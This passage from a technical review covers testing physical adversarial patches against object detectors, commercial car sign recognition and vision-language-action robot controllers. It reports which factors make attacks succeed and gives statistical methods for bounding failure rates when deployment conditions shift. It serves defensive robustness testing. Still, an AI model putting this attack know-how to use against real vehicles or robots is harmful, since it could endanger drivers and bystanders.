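Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) provide data in *REAP* for a rough estimate of both. They collected street photographs containing 14,651 road signs and worked out how to paste a patch on each sign with the right perspective and lighting. They compared this with a common shortcut, which puts the patch on a standard drawing of a sign over a random background. Against a Faster R-CNN detector trained to resist attacks, 10-by-10-inch patches built and scored on drawn signs succeeded 43.9% of the time. On the realistic images, patches built on drawn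 signs succeeded 2.7% of the time, and patches built on realistic images 5.1%. Taking the realistic images as deployment, the scoring error is about +41 points and the building error about −2. Preparing a separate patch for each sign raised success to 16.0%, so the building error grows to about −13 points if the attacker can do this.

The shortcut exaggerated the attack's success for all six detectors and all three patch sizes, by up to 61 points. It also poorly predicted which types of sign were most vulnerable. Lighting explained more of the gap than perspective did. Without the lighting correction, the attack's success rose by 23 points on one detector and 14 on another. The realistic patches were still digital. Hingun and colleagues checked the patches' positions and colours against 44 photographs of real patched signs, but did not check how often the attacks succeeded this way.

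Printing adversarial patches can reverse their ranking. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide cars from an overhead camera. In digital images, strips laid around the car cut the detector's confidence by 85.5%, and a patch on the roof cut it by 72.6%. They then printed both and filmed parked cars in direct sun. In two such comparisons, the roof patch cut confidence by 75% and 71%, while the strips cut it by 57% and 25%. Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the roof patch being more consistently visible.

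They also tried adding simulated rain, snow and fog to the optimisation, and concluded that this did not necessarily help. Whether it helped depends on the measure. With weather included, the digital roof patch reduced confidence by 54% instead of 73%, but it reduced mean average precision, a standard score for detection accuracy, slightly more.

### Breadth against peak strength

Optimising over a very wide range of transformations is the obvious way to avoid a building error, and Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) measured the downside in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*. They optimised patches to make the image classifier ResNet50 report one of 100 randomly chosen labels. During optimisation they restricted the range of one transformation, then tested each patch on 512 new images over the full range.

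For rotation, Fendley and colleagues allowed angles up to a limit on either side of upright and raised the limit in steps of 36 degrees. Wider limits gave higher average success over the full circle but lower success at the best angle. They suggest this could be because the optimisation averages the loss over rotated copies but updates the same upright pattern, so a region of the patch that works very well at one angle may compete with another region that works at a different angle. When the average includes many angles, the optimisation produces regions that work fairly well at most of them.

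Whether the wider range makes a better test therefore depends on deployment. Suppose a narrow patch succeeds 90% of the time within 20 degrees of upright and 5% of the time elsewhere, while a broad patch succeeds 60% of the time at every angle. If all angles are equally likely, the narrow patch succeeds only 14% of the time overall, so the broad one is far more dangerous. But cars don't see road signs upside down, and if every view is within 20 degrees of upright, a tester who optimised over the full circle would report 60% when an attacker could reach 90%. Similarly, in the stop-sign attacks described earlier, widening the range of sizes weakened the attack at the distances that mattered.

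Patch size had the largest effect in Fendley and colleagues' experiments. Success dropped steeply once the patch was less than about 30% as wide as the image. Patches optimised at large sizes also kept more of their effect when used small than patches optimised at small sizes did when used large. The researchers think a large patch forces the optimisation to rely less on individual pixels, which produces patterns that survive shrinking. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute the loss to neighbouring colours blending and fine detail disappearing when an image is resized or a patch is viewed from further away. Their optimisation groups pixels into larger areas of a single colour, and the resulting patches worked better against person detectors, both digitally and in front of a real camera.

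Position mattered less, with one exception. Fendley and colleagues placed patches at random, over the part of the image most important to the classifier's answer, or over the least important part. These are the success rates for the 15 target labels in the middle of their ranking:

| Position during optimisation | Tested on the most important part | Tested at random positions | Tested on the least important part |
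|---|---|---|---|
| Most important part | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least important part | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Patches optimised at random positions did about as well as those optimised over the important parts, so a tester loses little by choosing positions at random. However, patches optimised only over unimportant parts lost 23 points when moved to random positions. The target label mattered much more than position. With random positions throughout, success averaged 95% for the 15 easiest labels and 35% for the 15 hardest.

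### The same patch from many viewpoints

Most EOT tests rotate, stretch or dim a flat patch and paste it into a picture. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) test how well this predicts the behaviour of a printed patch and propose a replacement. They photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. They optimise a patch for one viewpoint, attach it to the object's surface in the reconstruction, and then move the virtual camera without changing the patch.

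To check the method, they printed the patches and stuck them on real objects in seven scenes: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They photographed each object from many positions, estimated the camera position for each photo, and rendered the reconstruction from those positions. The table shows how often an image classifier gave the label the attacker wanted.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed patch | Flat transformation | AdvScene |
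|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All images | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

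Yuan and Zhang summarise the bottom row as 99.3% agreement with the printed patches for AdvScene and 93.5% for the flat transformation. These figures are 100% minus the gap between average success rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring direction, the average error across the other eight rows is 6 percentage points for AdvScene and 19 for the flat transformation.

The flat transformation did worst at close range and steep angles, where it predicted 60% success for a patch that almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that a flat overlay can keep the pattern's front-facing appearance when a real surface would have turned away from the camera. In most other rows, the flat transformation underestimated the attack. AdvScene's estimates were much closer at short and medium distances, but beyond 3 metres it overestimated success by 15 to 17 points, probably because the object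 then covers few pixels, so small reconstruction errors matter more.

In one row, for distances of 1 to 3 metres, the printed patch worked better beyond 45 degrees than head-on, so a steep angle alone doesn't stop it from working. The rows may differ because different objects dominate the photographs in each, and seven objects are too few to average that out.

### The operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang give a formal definition of the operational envelope, which came up earlier with the stop-sign attacks. If θ describes the camera's direction, its position relative to the object and its lens settings, and S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

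E = {θ : S(θ) = 1}.

The envelope itself doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs. That information enters only when the tester calculates a failure rate for a particular deployment distribution D:

F = P(θ is in E), with θ drawn from D.

With sensor noise, S(θ) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and F is its average over D. With or without noise, a tester who has mapped the envelope can recalculate F for a new deployment without repeating the experiment.

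For example, one camera might always stay within 1 metre of the object and another between 1 and 3 metres away, with each spending equal time in the three ranges of angle. The printed-patch results in the table give success rates of 31% for the close camera and 59% for the distant one. AdvScene gives 30% and 60%. The flat transformation gives 56% and 49%, so a tester who relied on it would protect the wrong camera first. The recalculation removes only the scoring error, because an attacker who knew the camera stayed close could build a different patch with a different envelope.

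Yuan and Zhang then mapped envelopes in 59 reconstructed scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 rendered views of each. Targeted attacks mostly worked near the viewpoint they were optimised for. Rolling the camera made little difference, because it hardly changes how much of the patch is visible. In the driving scenes the envelopes were lopsided, since a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. A patch also depended heavily on its surroundings. When the researchers moved a targeted patch to the same type of object in another scene, its success rate fell nearly to the level measured with no patch.

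They also varied the strength of EOT during optimisation:

| EOT setting | Views per step | Rotation | Shift | Change of size | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original view only | None | None | None | Almost none beyond the original view |
| Weak | 4 | Up to 5° | Up to 3 pixels | 0.95 to 1.05 | Slightly larger |
| Strong | 8 | Up to 20° | Up to 12 pixels | 0.7 to 1.25 | Much larger |
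| Very strong | 16 | Up to 30° | Up to 18 pixels | 0.6 to 1.4 | No consistent gain over strong |

The number of views per step increased with the transformation ranges, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more samples from that of wider transformations. Geometric changes alone did nearly as well as the full set across viewing angles, while blur and camera degradation alone achieved almost nothing. Very strong EOT did not lower peak success, whereas the widest rotations did in Fendley and colleagues' tests, but a range of 30 degrees may be too narrow to show a trade-off between breadth and peak success.

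Yuan and Zhang found geometry important when they changed the transformations used to build the patch, whereas Hingun and colleagues found that lighting mattered more than perspective when they changed how they scored it. When Hingun and colleagues varied colours while building the patch, success barely changed, which is consistent with Yuan and Zhang's result. On this evidence, a tester should take most care over geometry when optimising an attack, and over both geometry and lighting when measuring its success.

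### Commercial traffic-sign systems

The attackers in most of these experiments had full access to the network they were attacking. Commercial products usually have secret networks, as well as cameras and software that academic tests leave out. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how much these differences matter. They reproduced three published methods for hiding road signs, built the attacks on two publicly available detectors, and tried them on four recent car models from leading brands.

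The study tested only 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, because some of the cars recognise only one of the two types of sign. The attack failed in all three runs for 28 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the attacks between models. The academic results could also be too low, as one of the two combinations that always worked used a method with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%.

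Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely, since three failures in a row are compatible with a rate as high as 63%. The difference between 6.7% and 51.6% is harder to attribute to chance, but all the runs took place at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, and the speed and light may have contributed to it.

Wang and colleagues think that memory explains much of the gap. In three of the four cars, the system remembered a sign until the car had passed it, even if the researchers showed the sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work throughout the approach, while a false sign has to fool the system only once. Suppose the approach contains m moments at which the system could detect and store a sign, and the attack works at each moment with independent probability f. Then

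P(sign stays hidden) = f^m and P(false sign is stored) = 1 − (1 − f)^m.

With f = 50% and m = 5, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and showing a false one works 97% of the time, although both attacks would score 50% on a frame-by-frame test. The real difference is probably smaller, because the light and the car's path change little during one approach, so the moments aren't independent.

When Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to six academic detectors, the average success of the transferred hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. The prediction about false signs also has some support, since *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 97% success with them on two commercial systems.

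Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks were against a car that did. Differences between the public detectors and the carmakers' own networks probably matter too, but outsiders can't inspect those networks.

### What a controller adds

All of these experiments test perception. A wrong label doesn't move the camera, so the tester can choose the viewpoints in advance. An attack on a controller changes its actions, and those actions affect which viewpoints come next. Weighting the envelope by how often each viewpoint occurs in ordinary operation therefore no longer gives the right failure rate.

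A patch might disrupt a robot arm's wrist camera only when viewed within 30 degrees of head-on. If the arm's first wrong movement turns the camera away from the patch and out of that range, the arm gets a good observation and may recover. If the movement turns the camera towards the patch, the errors continue. The range is the same in both cases, so only a closed-loop test can tell them apart. The test also has to vary the conditions that matter for the task, such as where the arm starts and how quickly it responds.

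Few studies have measured how much of an attack's effect on a controller remains after the move from simulation to a real robot. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, optimised the surface pattern of a small ball to disrupt a two-armed robot when the ball lies in its workspace. They varied the pattern's rotation, size, brightness and contrast during optimisation, and scored the attack by whether the robot completed its task. On a real robot, the ball kept 81.4% of its simulated effect with one vision-language-action model and 82.2% with the other. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which also optimised objects in simulation, reports a slight loss on real hardware and attributes it to lighting, shadows and print quality.

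A real robot can also tolerate some errors that a simulated one would not. Lu and colleagues suggest that path smoothing and mechanical redundancy in the arm partly compensate for wrong decisions. A simulator without these features would make the attack look more dangerous than it is.

The losses for robots are much smaller than the drop for commercial road-sign systems, but the two are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues optimised the ball against the same two models that they then ran on the real robot, whereas the attackers did not know the carmakers' networks. The 81% and 82% therefore measure how well an attack works after a change of surroundings, and provide very little evidence of how well it would work against a different controller.

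## What can be tested when the deployment distribution is unknown?

A tester who knows the deployment distribution can correct old results for it, but it is usually unknown before a controller goes into use, and it changes later as sensors age or the robot moves to another building. Without knowing it, a tester can still bound the failure rate, but only by assuming something about how far deployment can differ from the test. Testers can reweight old runs, bound the effect of any change, look for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, or search over physical parameters such as noise and camera angle.

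### Reweighting old runs

Suppose a tester ran a warehouse robot 1,000 times. It failed in 9 of 900 runs in bright light and 20 of 100 in dim light, an overall failure rate of 2.9%. At a new site, the light is dim half the time. To estimate the failure rate there, the tester weights each old run by how much more common its conditions are at the new site. A bright run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a dim run gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the estimate is

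(9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5)/1,000 = 10.5%.

This is the correction used in importance sampling, applied to existing runs. It assumes that the tester knows the new mix of conditions and that the robot fails as often in each kind of light as before. If dim light at the new site is darker than anything in the test, the estimated failure rate may be far too low.

The estimate also depends heavily on the 100 dim runs. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of runs is N/E[w²], where N is the number of runs and w is the weight of each. Here that is 1,000/2.78 ≈ 360. The variance of these weights equals the χ² divergence, so E[w²] = 1 + χ². Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) define this distance in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of decision-making under uncertain distributions.

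The weights can become very large when the noise is wider in use than in the test. For the GPS car, going from a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in the test to 0.6 in use gives E[w²] = 1.11, so 1,000 old drives are about as informative as 900 new ones. Above 0.71 metres (√2 times the tested value), the variance of the weights is infinite, and a few extreme drives dominate the estimate however many the tester has. Long episodes make the problem worse because the weights multiply, as with importance sampling. Over 300 independent readings at 0.6 metres, E[w²] reaches about 10¹⁴. Reweighting therefore works best for conditions that take one value per run, such as the light level or the camera's position.

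Reweighting test results cannot show how a robot performs in a condition that the test never sampled. If the test had no fog, the new site has fog 5% of the time, and the robot fails in 10.5% of runs without fog, its overall failure rate at the site could be anywhere from 10.0% (it never fails in fog) to 15.0% (it always does). The χ² divergence is infinite in this case, and only trials in fog can narrow the range.

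### Bounding the change

A tester who can't calculate weights can still limit the effect of a change. The total variation distance TV(D, T) is, as before, the largest difference between the probabilities that the deployment distribution D and the test distribution T give to any event. For a loss L between 0 and 1,

|E_D[L] − E_T[L]| ≤ TV(D, T).

For failure rates, this follows from the definition because failure is an event. A controller that fails 5% of the time in the test can fail at most 25% of the time in use if the distance is 0.2. The failure rate reaches 25% if the change moves a probability of 0.2 from conditions where the controller succeeds to conditions where it fails.

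The bound covers fog, broken sensors and anything else the test left out. Because it holds for every perturbation separately, the failure rate under the strongest possible attack also can't change by more than TV(D, T). But the tester has to start from the true worst-case failure rate under T, and a PGD or EOT search may have underestimated it.

The total variation bound is often very loose. In the warehouse, the share of dim runs rose from 10% to 50%, a distance of 0.4, so the bound allows a failure rate of up to 42.9%, while the reweighted estimate was 10.5%. Total variation also doesn't measure how much an observation changes. If a camera pixel that was almost never black in the test goes permanently black, the distance between the old and new image distributions is close to 1. The bound is then useless, even though the controller may not react at all.

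### The worst distribution in an ambiguity set

A more flexible approach is to define an ambiguity set U around the test distribution and look for its most harmful member. If an attacker is also present, the tester has to

maximise over d and D: E_{t~D}[L(t(x + d))], with d within the perturbation budget and D in U.

Without the limit on D, the maximum would put all the probability on the single most harmful transformation. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) found the same collapse when they trained classifiers against distributions of perturbations, and added a term that rewards more spread-out distributions.

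This objective gives the highest failure rate that deployment could produce, because both d and D are chosen to do harm. Only a lucky or well-informed attacker would achieve that rate. An attacker who doesn't know D might instead want a perturbation that works even under the least favourable distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, built attacks of this kind on small photographs. Their method attacked six versions of each image, such as flipped, cropped and brightened ones, and gave more weight to the versions that were hardest to attack, whereas EOT weighted all six equally. Across four classifiers, the share of images on which the attack beat all six versions was on average 9.39% higher than with EOT, for example 60.0% instead of 55.9%.

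Ambiguity sets often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(D, T) = E_D[log(D(t)/T(t))],

which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The set contains every D with KL(D, T) ≤ r, and r is its radius. Searching all these distributions directly looks impossible, but a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues prove in their survey, reduces the problem to one number. It implies that for any bounded function f,

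E_D[f] ≤ KL(D, T) + log E_T[exp(f)].

Setting f = L/λ and multiplying by λ gives an upper bound for every λ > 0, and the lowest of these bounds is exact:

max over D of E_D[L] = min over λ > 0 of {λr + λ log E_T[exp(L/λ)]}.

The right-hand side needs only runs from the original test. For a controller with a 1% failure rate and r = 0.05, the minimum is at λ = 0.57, which gives

0.57 × (0.05 + log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(1/0.57))) = 0.055.

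The failure rate can rise to about 5.5% under the worst distribution, which makes every failing condition 5.5 times as common and every other condition slightly rarer. For comparison, widening the GPS noise by 23% gives a divergence of about 0.05. Divergences of independent readings add up, so widening the noise by 20% in each of 300 readings gives a divergence of about 11. If the test allows a divergence that large, this controller is certain to fail in the worst case.

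The failure rate can grow by an even larger factor when failures are rare. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the formula applied directly to those runs gives a worst case of 0%, because reweighting successful runs cannot produce failures. If the tester instead starts from the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is 0.1%, the worst case within radius 0.05 is 2.3%.

For failure rates, the KL ball also makes the joint search over d and D much easier. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that worst cases over KL balls depend only on how the losses are distributed. The worst-case failure rate therefore depends only on the ordinary failure rate and rises with it, so the best attack under T is also the best attack over the KL ball. A tester can run the ordinary attack first and then apply the formula. For the GPS car under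 attack, the ordinary crash rate is 34.5% and the worst-case rate is about 50%.

If a camera never produced a black frame in the test but sometimes produces one in use, KL(D, T) is infinite, so no KL ball around T contains D, however large its radius r. The KL ball is also a poor way to allow for sampling error, because a ball around a finite set of recorded noise values contains only reweighted versions of those values. It therefore can't contain the true distribution if that is continuous.

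### Wasserstein balls and ordinary attacks

A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues compare the distributions to piles of sand, where the distance is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other. A dead pixel shifts the distribution very little and a black frame shifts it a finite distance, so a large enough Wasserstein ball includes both.

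Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a formula for the worst case in such a ball. If c(z', z) is the cost of changing observation z into z' and ρ is the radius, the highest expected loss is

min over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + E_{z~T}[max over z' of (L(z') − γc(z', z))]}.

The inner maximum is an attack on a single observation in which distance is penalized instead of being held under a fixed limit. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show that if the radius limits the largest move, the worst case is the same as under an ordinary attack with a fixed limit per input, and their algorithm becomes PGD. The attacker is stronger if the radius limits only the average move.

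In the GPS car example, an attacker who can see the receiver's error before changing it causes many more crashes when only the average change is bounded. If the attacker can move each error by at most 5 centimetres, the crash rate rises from 4.6% to 5.7%. If only the average change has to stay within 5 centimetres, the crash rate rises to 24%, because the attacker can leave most drives alone and push every error between 0.58 and 1 metre just past the 1-metre limit.

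For neural networks, the inner attack is usually too hard to solve exactly. Sinha and colleagues can guarantee a solution only when the loss is smooth and the radius is small enough. At larger radii, a search may miss the worst case.

The worst distribution can also be an odd test case because it often consists of a few altered copies of the recorded data. In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a network to transform the recorded distribution smoothly into a harmful one, then draw new samples from the harmful distribution. They suggest using these samples to test engineering systems such as power networks, though their image experiments did not involve a control loop.

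### Who chooses the radius

The test data can't determine how different deployment will be. According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, a properly calibrated Wasserstein ball can serve as a confidence set for an unknown distribution. But that calibration covers only the error from having a finite sample, not changes in deployment conditions such as different weather or a camera from another supplier.

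A tester can measure how much conditions changed between earlier sites or seasons and use the largest change as the radius. Another option is to report how large the radius can get before the failure rate passes an accepted limit. For example, the controller with a 1% failure rate stays below 5% up to a KL radius of 0.041. If a test needs a fixed radius, someone other than the developer should set it before the results are in, because a developer could make almost any controller pass by choosing a small one.

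### Searching over physical parameters

Engineers may find a KL radius hard to interpret, but they can usually say how far a camera might tilt. A tester can therefore describe deployment by a list θ of physical parameters, such as noise level, blur, viewing angle and delay, give each a range, and

maximise over d and θ: E_{t~T_θ}[L(t(x + d))],

where T_θ is the transformation distribution with those parameters. This assumes that the list is complete and the ranges are wide enough. The search can also get large. Five levels of each of four parameters give 625 combinations, and 300 runs of each would take 187,500 runs. Many benchmarks limit the work by varying one factor at a time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) replaces the background of each scene with five others and, separately, shifts its colours at four strengths. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) lists object positions,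 the number of objects, textures, lighting and camera pose. As Sawada and Kasahara's combined trials showed, such tests can miss failures that need several disturbances at once.

Testers should report results for each condition separately. If deployment could be any mixture of the tested conditions, the worst possible failure rate is the highest rate found in any one condition, and an average over conditions hides it. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which changes the scene while a robot is working, shows that the worst condition also depends on the controller. Moving the target reduced performance most for 11 of 14 controllers, a camera shift for one, and sensor noise for the other two. Timing can matter too, since some controllers failed when the camera shifted mid-task but could complete the same task when the camera started in its new position.

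The worst result among many test conditions is partly bad luck. If a controller has a true failure rate of 10% in each of 20 conditions and the tester runs each condition 20 times, there is a 59% chance that at least one condition will have an observed failure rate of 25% or more. The tester should repeat the worst conditions with new runs before reporting them.

Most EOT tests use the same parameter ranges for every scene. For example, Yuan and Zhang varied brightness between 0.75 and 1.25 times the original throughout their main experiments. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapt the transformations to each scene in *AdvDyn*, a study of patterns that hide people from infrared detectors. They describe adding more noise and simulated thermal drift in cluttered scenes, and more blur when the person is far away. Adaptive ranges could make a test more realistic by avoiding unlikely combinations,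 but the rule that sets them is a further assumption. Unless one of its coefficients is negative, the published formula contradicts their description by lowering the strength in cluttered scenes.

Chen and colleagues don't compare adaptive and fixed ranges in their main results, so the benefit of adaptive ranges is unknown. The study does show why results for each scene matter. A general pattern succeeded 77% of the time on average, but the rate was 94% indoors, 82% in open country and 53% in a city. In the city, a pattern designed for open country succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 80% for one designed for the city.

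### What weaker assumptions cost

All these methods can be applied to the same change in the GPS car. Suppose the tester measured a crash rate of 4.6% with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 metres, but the standard deviation in deployment is 0.6 metres. Each row of the table uses an assumption just wide enough to include the true distribution.

| Method | What the tester assumes | Highest possible crash rate |
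|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The exact new noise distribution | 9.6% |
| Parameter search | Gaussian noise, standard deviation at most 0.6 metres | 9.6% |
| KL ball | Divergence at most 0.038 | 11.3% |
| Total variation | Distance at most 0.088 | 13.3% |
| Wasserstein ball | Average move at most 8 centimetres | 31% |

Parameter search gives the true rate of 9.6% without requiring the exact distribution, but only because the noise here is Gaussian. The Wasserstein ball gives by far the highest figure because it allows errors to be concentrated just past the point where the car hits a wall.

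### Learning the distribution from use

Data recorded during operation can replace some of these assumptions. Driving simulators often give the planning software the exact positions of other road users, so the simulated car may behave differently from a real one. In *Machine Learning Based Methods for Virtual Validation of Autonomous Driving*, a thesis written at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, Johansson (2021) trained a network on sensor errors recorded on European roads and used it to add realistic errors to those positions.

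At each time step, the network outputs a weighted mixture of probability distributions for the error, taking into account the errors it has already generated. It can therefore produce errors that last for many steps, unlike independent noise. Because Johansson modelled the errors in the final position estimates, the model also captures mistakes made when the car combines its sensor readings.

Such a model can learn only from what the logs contain. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 hours of logs won't include it. The logs must also include a more accurate reference measurement, because the error can't be determined without one.

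### Predicting failures from edited images

If a condition is missing from the logs, a tester may be able to simulate it by editing real images. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) took camera images from the start of ordinary robot runs and used an image generator to change one thing, such as the lighting or table colour. It measured how unfamiliar each edited image was to the controller by comparing the controller's internal representation of it with those of ordinary images.

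They set the threshold for "unfamiliar" so that the share of ordinary images above it matched the controller's ordinary failure rate. The predicted success rate in a new condition is then

1 − (share of edited images above the threshold).

The predictions were checked in more than 500 grasping trials on a real robot arm. The trials tested two diffusion-policy controllers under twelve changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. Both controllers succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one controller's success rate to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

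| Measure | Hybrid controller | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and real success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

Majumdar and colleagues say these errors are roughly within the noise of about 20 trials per condition. That seems right for the hybrid controller, since a success rate measured over 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average when the true rate is 50%. An average error of 19 points is about twice that, so it probably includes real prediction errors. The predictions for the standard diffusion policy also depended on how many ordinary images the method used for comparison, and a tester without hardware results would have trouble choosing that number.

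The method uses only the first image of each run, so it can't predict failures that develop later. It also can't detect invisible changes, such as a heavier object. But its ranking was good enough to guide training. After the team collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where it predicted the worst performance, the hybrid controller's success in those conditions rose by a factor of 2 to 7.

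*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) extended the idea to closed-loop tests. A video model generates what the robot's four cameras would show after each planned movement, and the controller responds to the generated images. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. For their best controller, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across different kinds of change. The simulator correctly predicted that a new object to handle would lower success the most, followed by a new background and then distracting objects.

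However, the predicted success rates were too low, and the correlation covers only a handful of conditions. Episodes lasted eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The team still found dangerous behaviour in simulation, such as a robot touching a person's hand while reaching for a block, and reproduced it with real props. On this evidence, both methods are useful for deciding which conditions to test on hardware, but neither can replace hardware trials when a regulator needs a failure rate.

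### Drift and when to test again

Waiting for failures is a slow way to notice that conditions have changed. In the earlier example where the standard deviation of the GPS error was 0.30 metres instead of 0.25, the first crash would come after about 1,200 drives on average. If the car can compare its readings with a reference, 200 independent readings can reveal the change, because that is enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 5%.

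The monitor has to check signals that reveal the fault. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) considers two faults in a robot arm. If the motors have a constant bias, the arm goes to the wrong place and the joint readings show the error. If the joint sensors have a constant offset, the arm is in the wrong place but the joint readings look normal. A monitor that compares each joint reading with its command would miss this second fault, which shows up only in the camera images.

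Results can change without drift. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), an unchanged robot controller succeeded in 14 of 16 runs of one task, then in 8 of 16 when the researchers repeated the runs with the same random seeds. A standard test gives p = 0.031 for this difference, so a monitor with the usual 5% threshold would have raised an alarm. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A monthly check with a 2% false-alarm rate has a 22% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

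The right response to real drift depends on its cause. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, argues that a loose camera mount needs repair, whereas repeated failures on a new type of object may justify more training. Retraining after every deviation could teach the controller to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. To tell these cases apart, the review recommends recording the observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software versions, any human intervention and the verified outcome.

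Operators can set some triggers for a new test in advance. In the warehouse example, the robot fails in 1% of runs in bright light and 20% in dim light, so its overall failure rate exceeds 5% once more than about 21% of runs are in dim light. The operator can monitor the share of dim-light runs without new trials, and retest or restrict the robot when that share gets too high. New trials should start immediately if the robot meets a condition outside the tested range, because no reweighting of old runs covers it, or if the controller changes, because the old results describe a different system. *Physical AI* recommends that these trials include the conditions that caused failures, tasks that used to succeed and a representative range of ordinary use, and exclude runs the developers used to improve the controller.

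If the original test included an attack, the tester also has to search for a new perturbation, because reusing the old one would repeat the building error described earlier.
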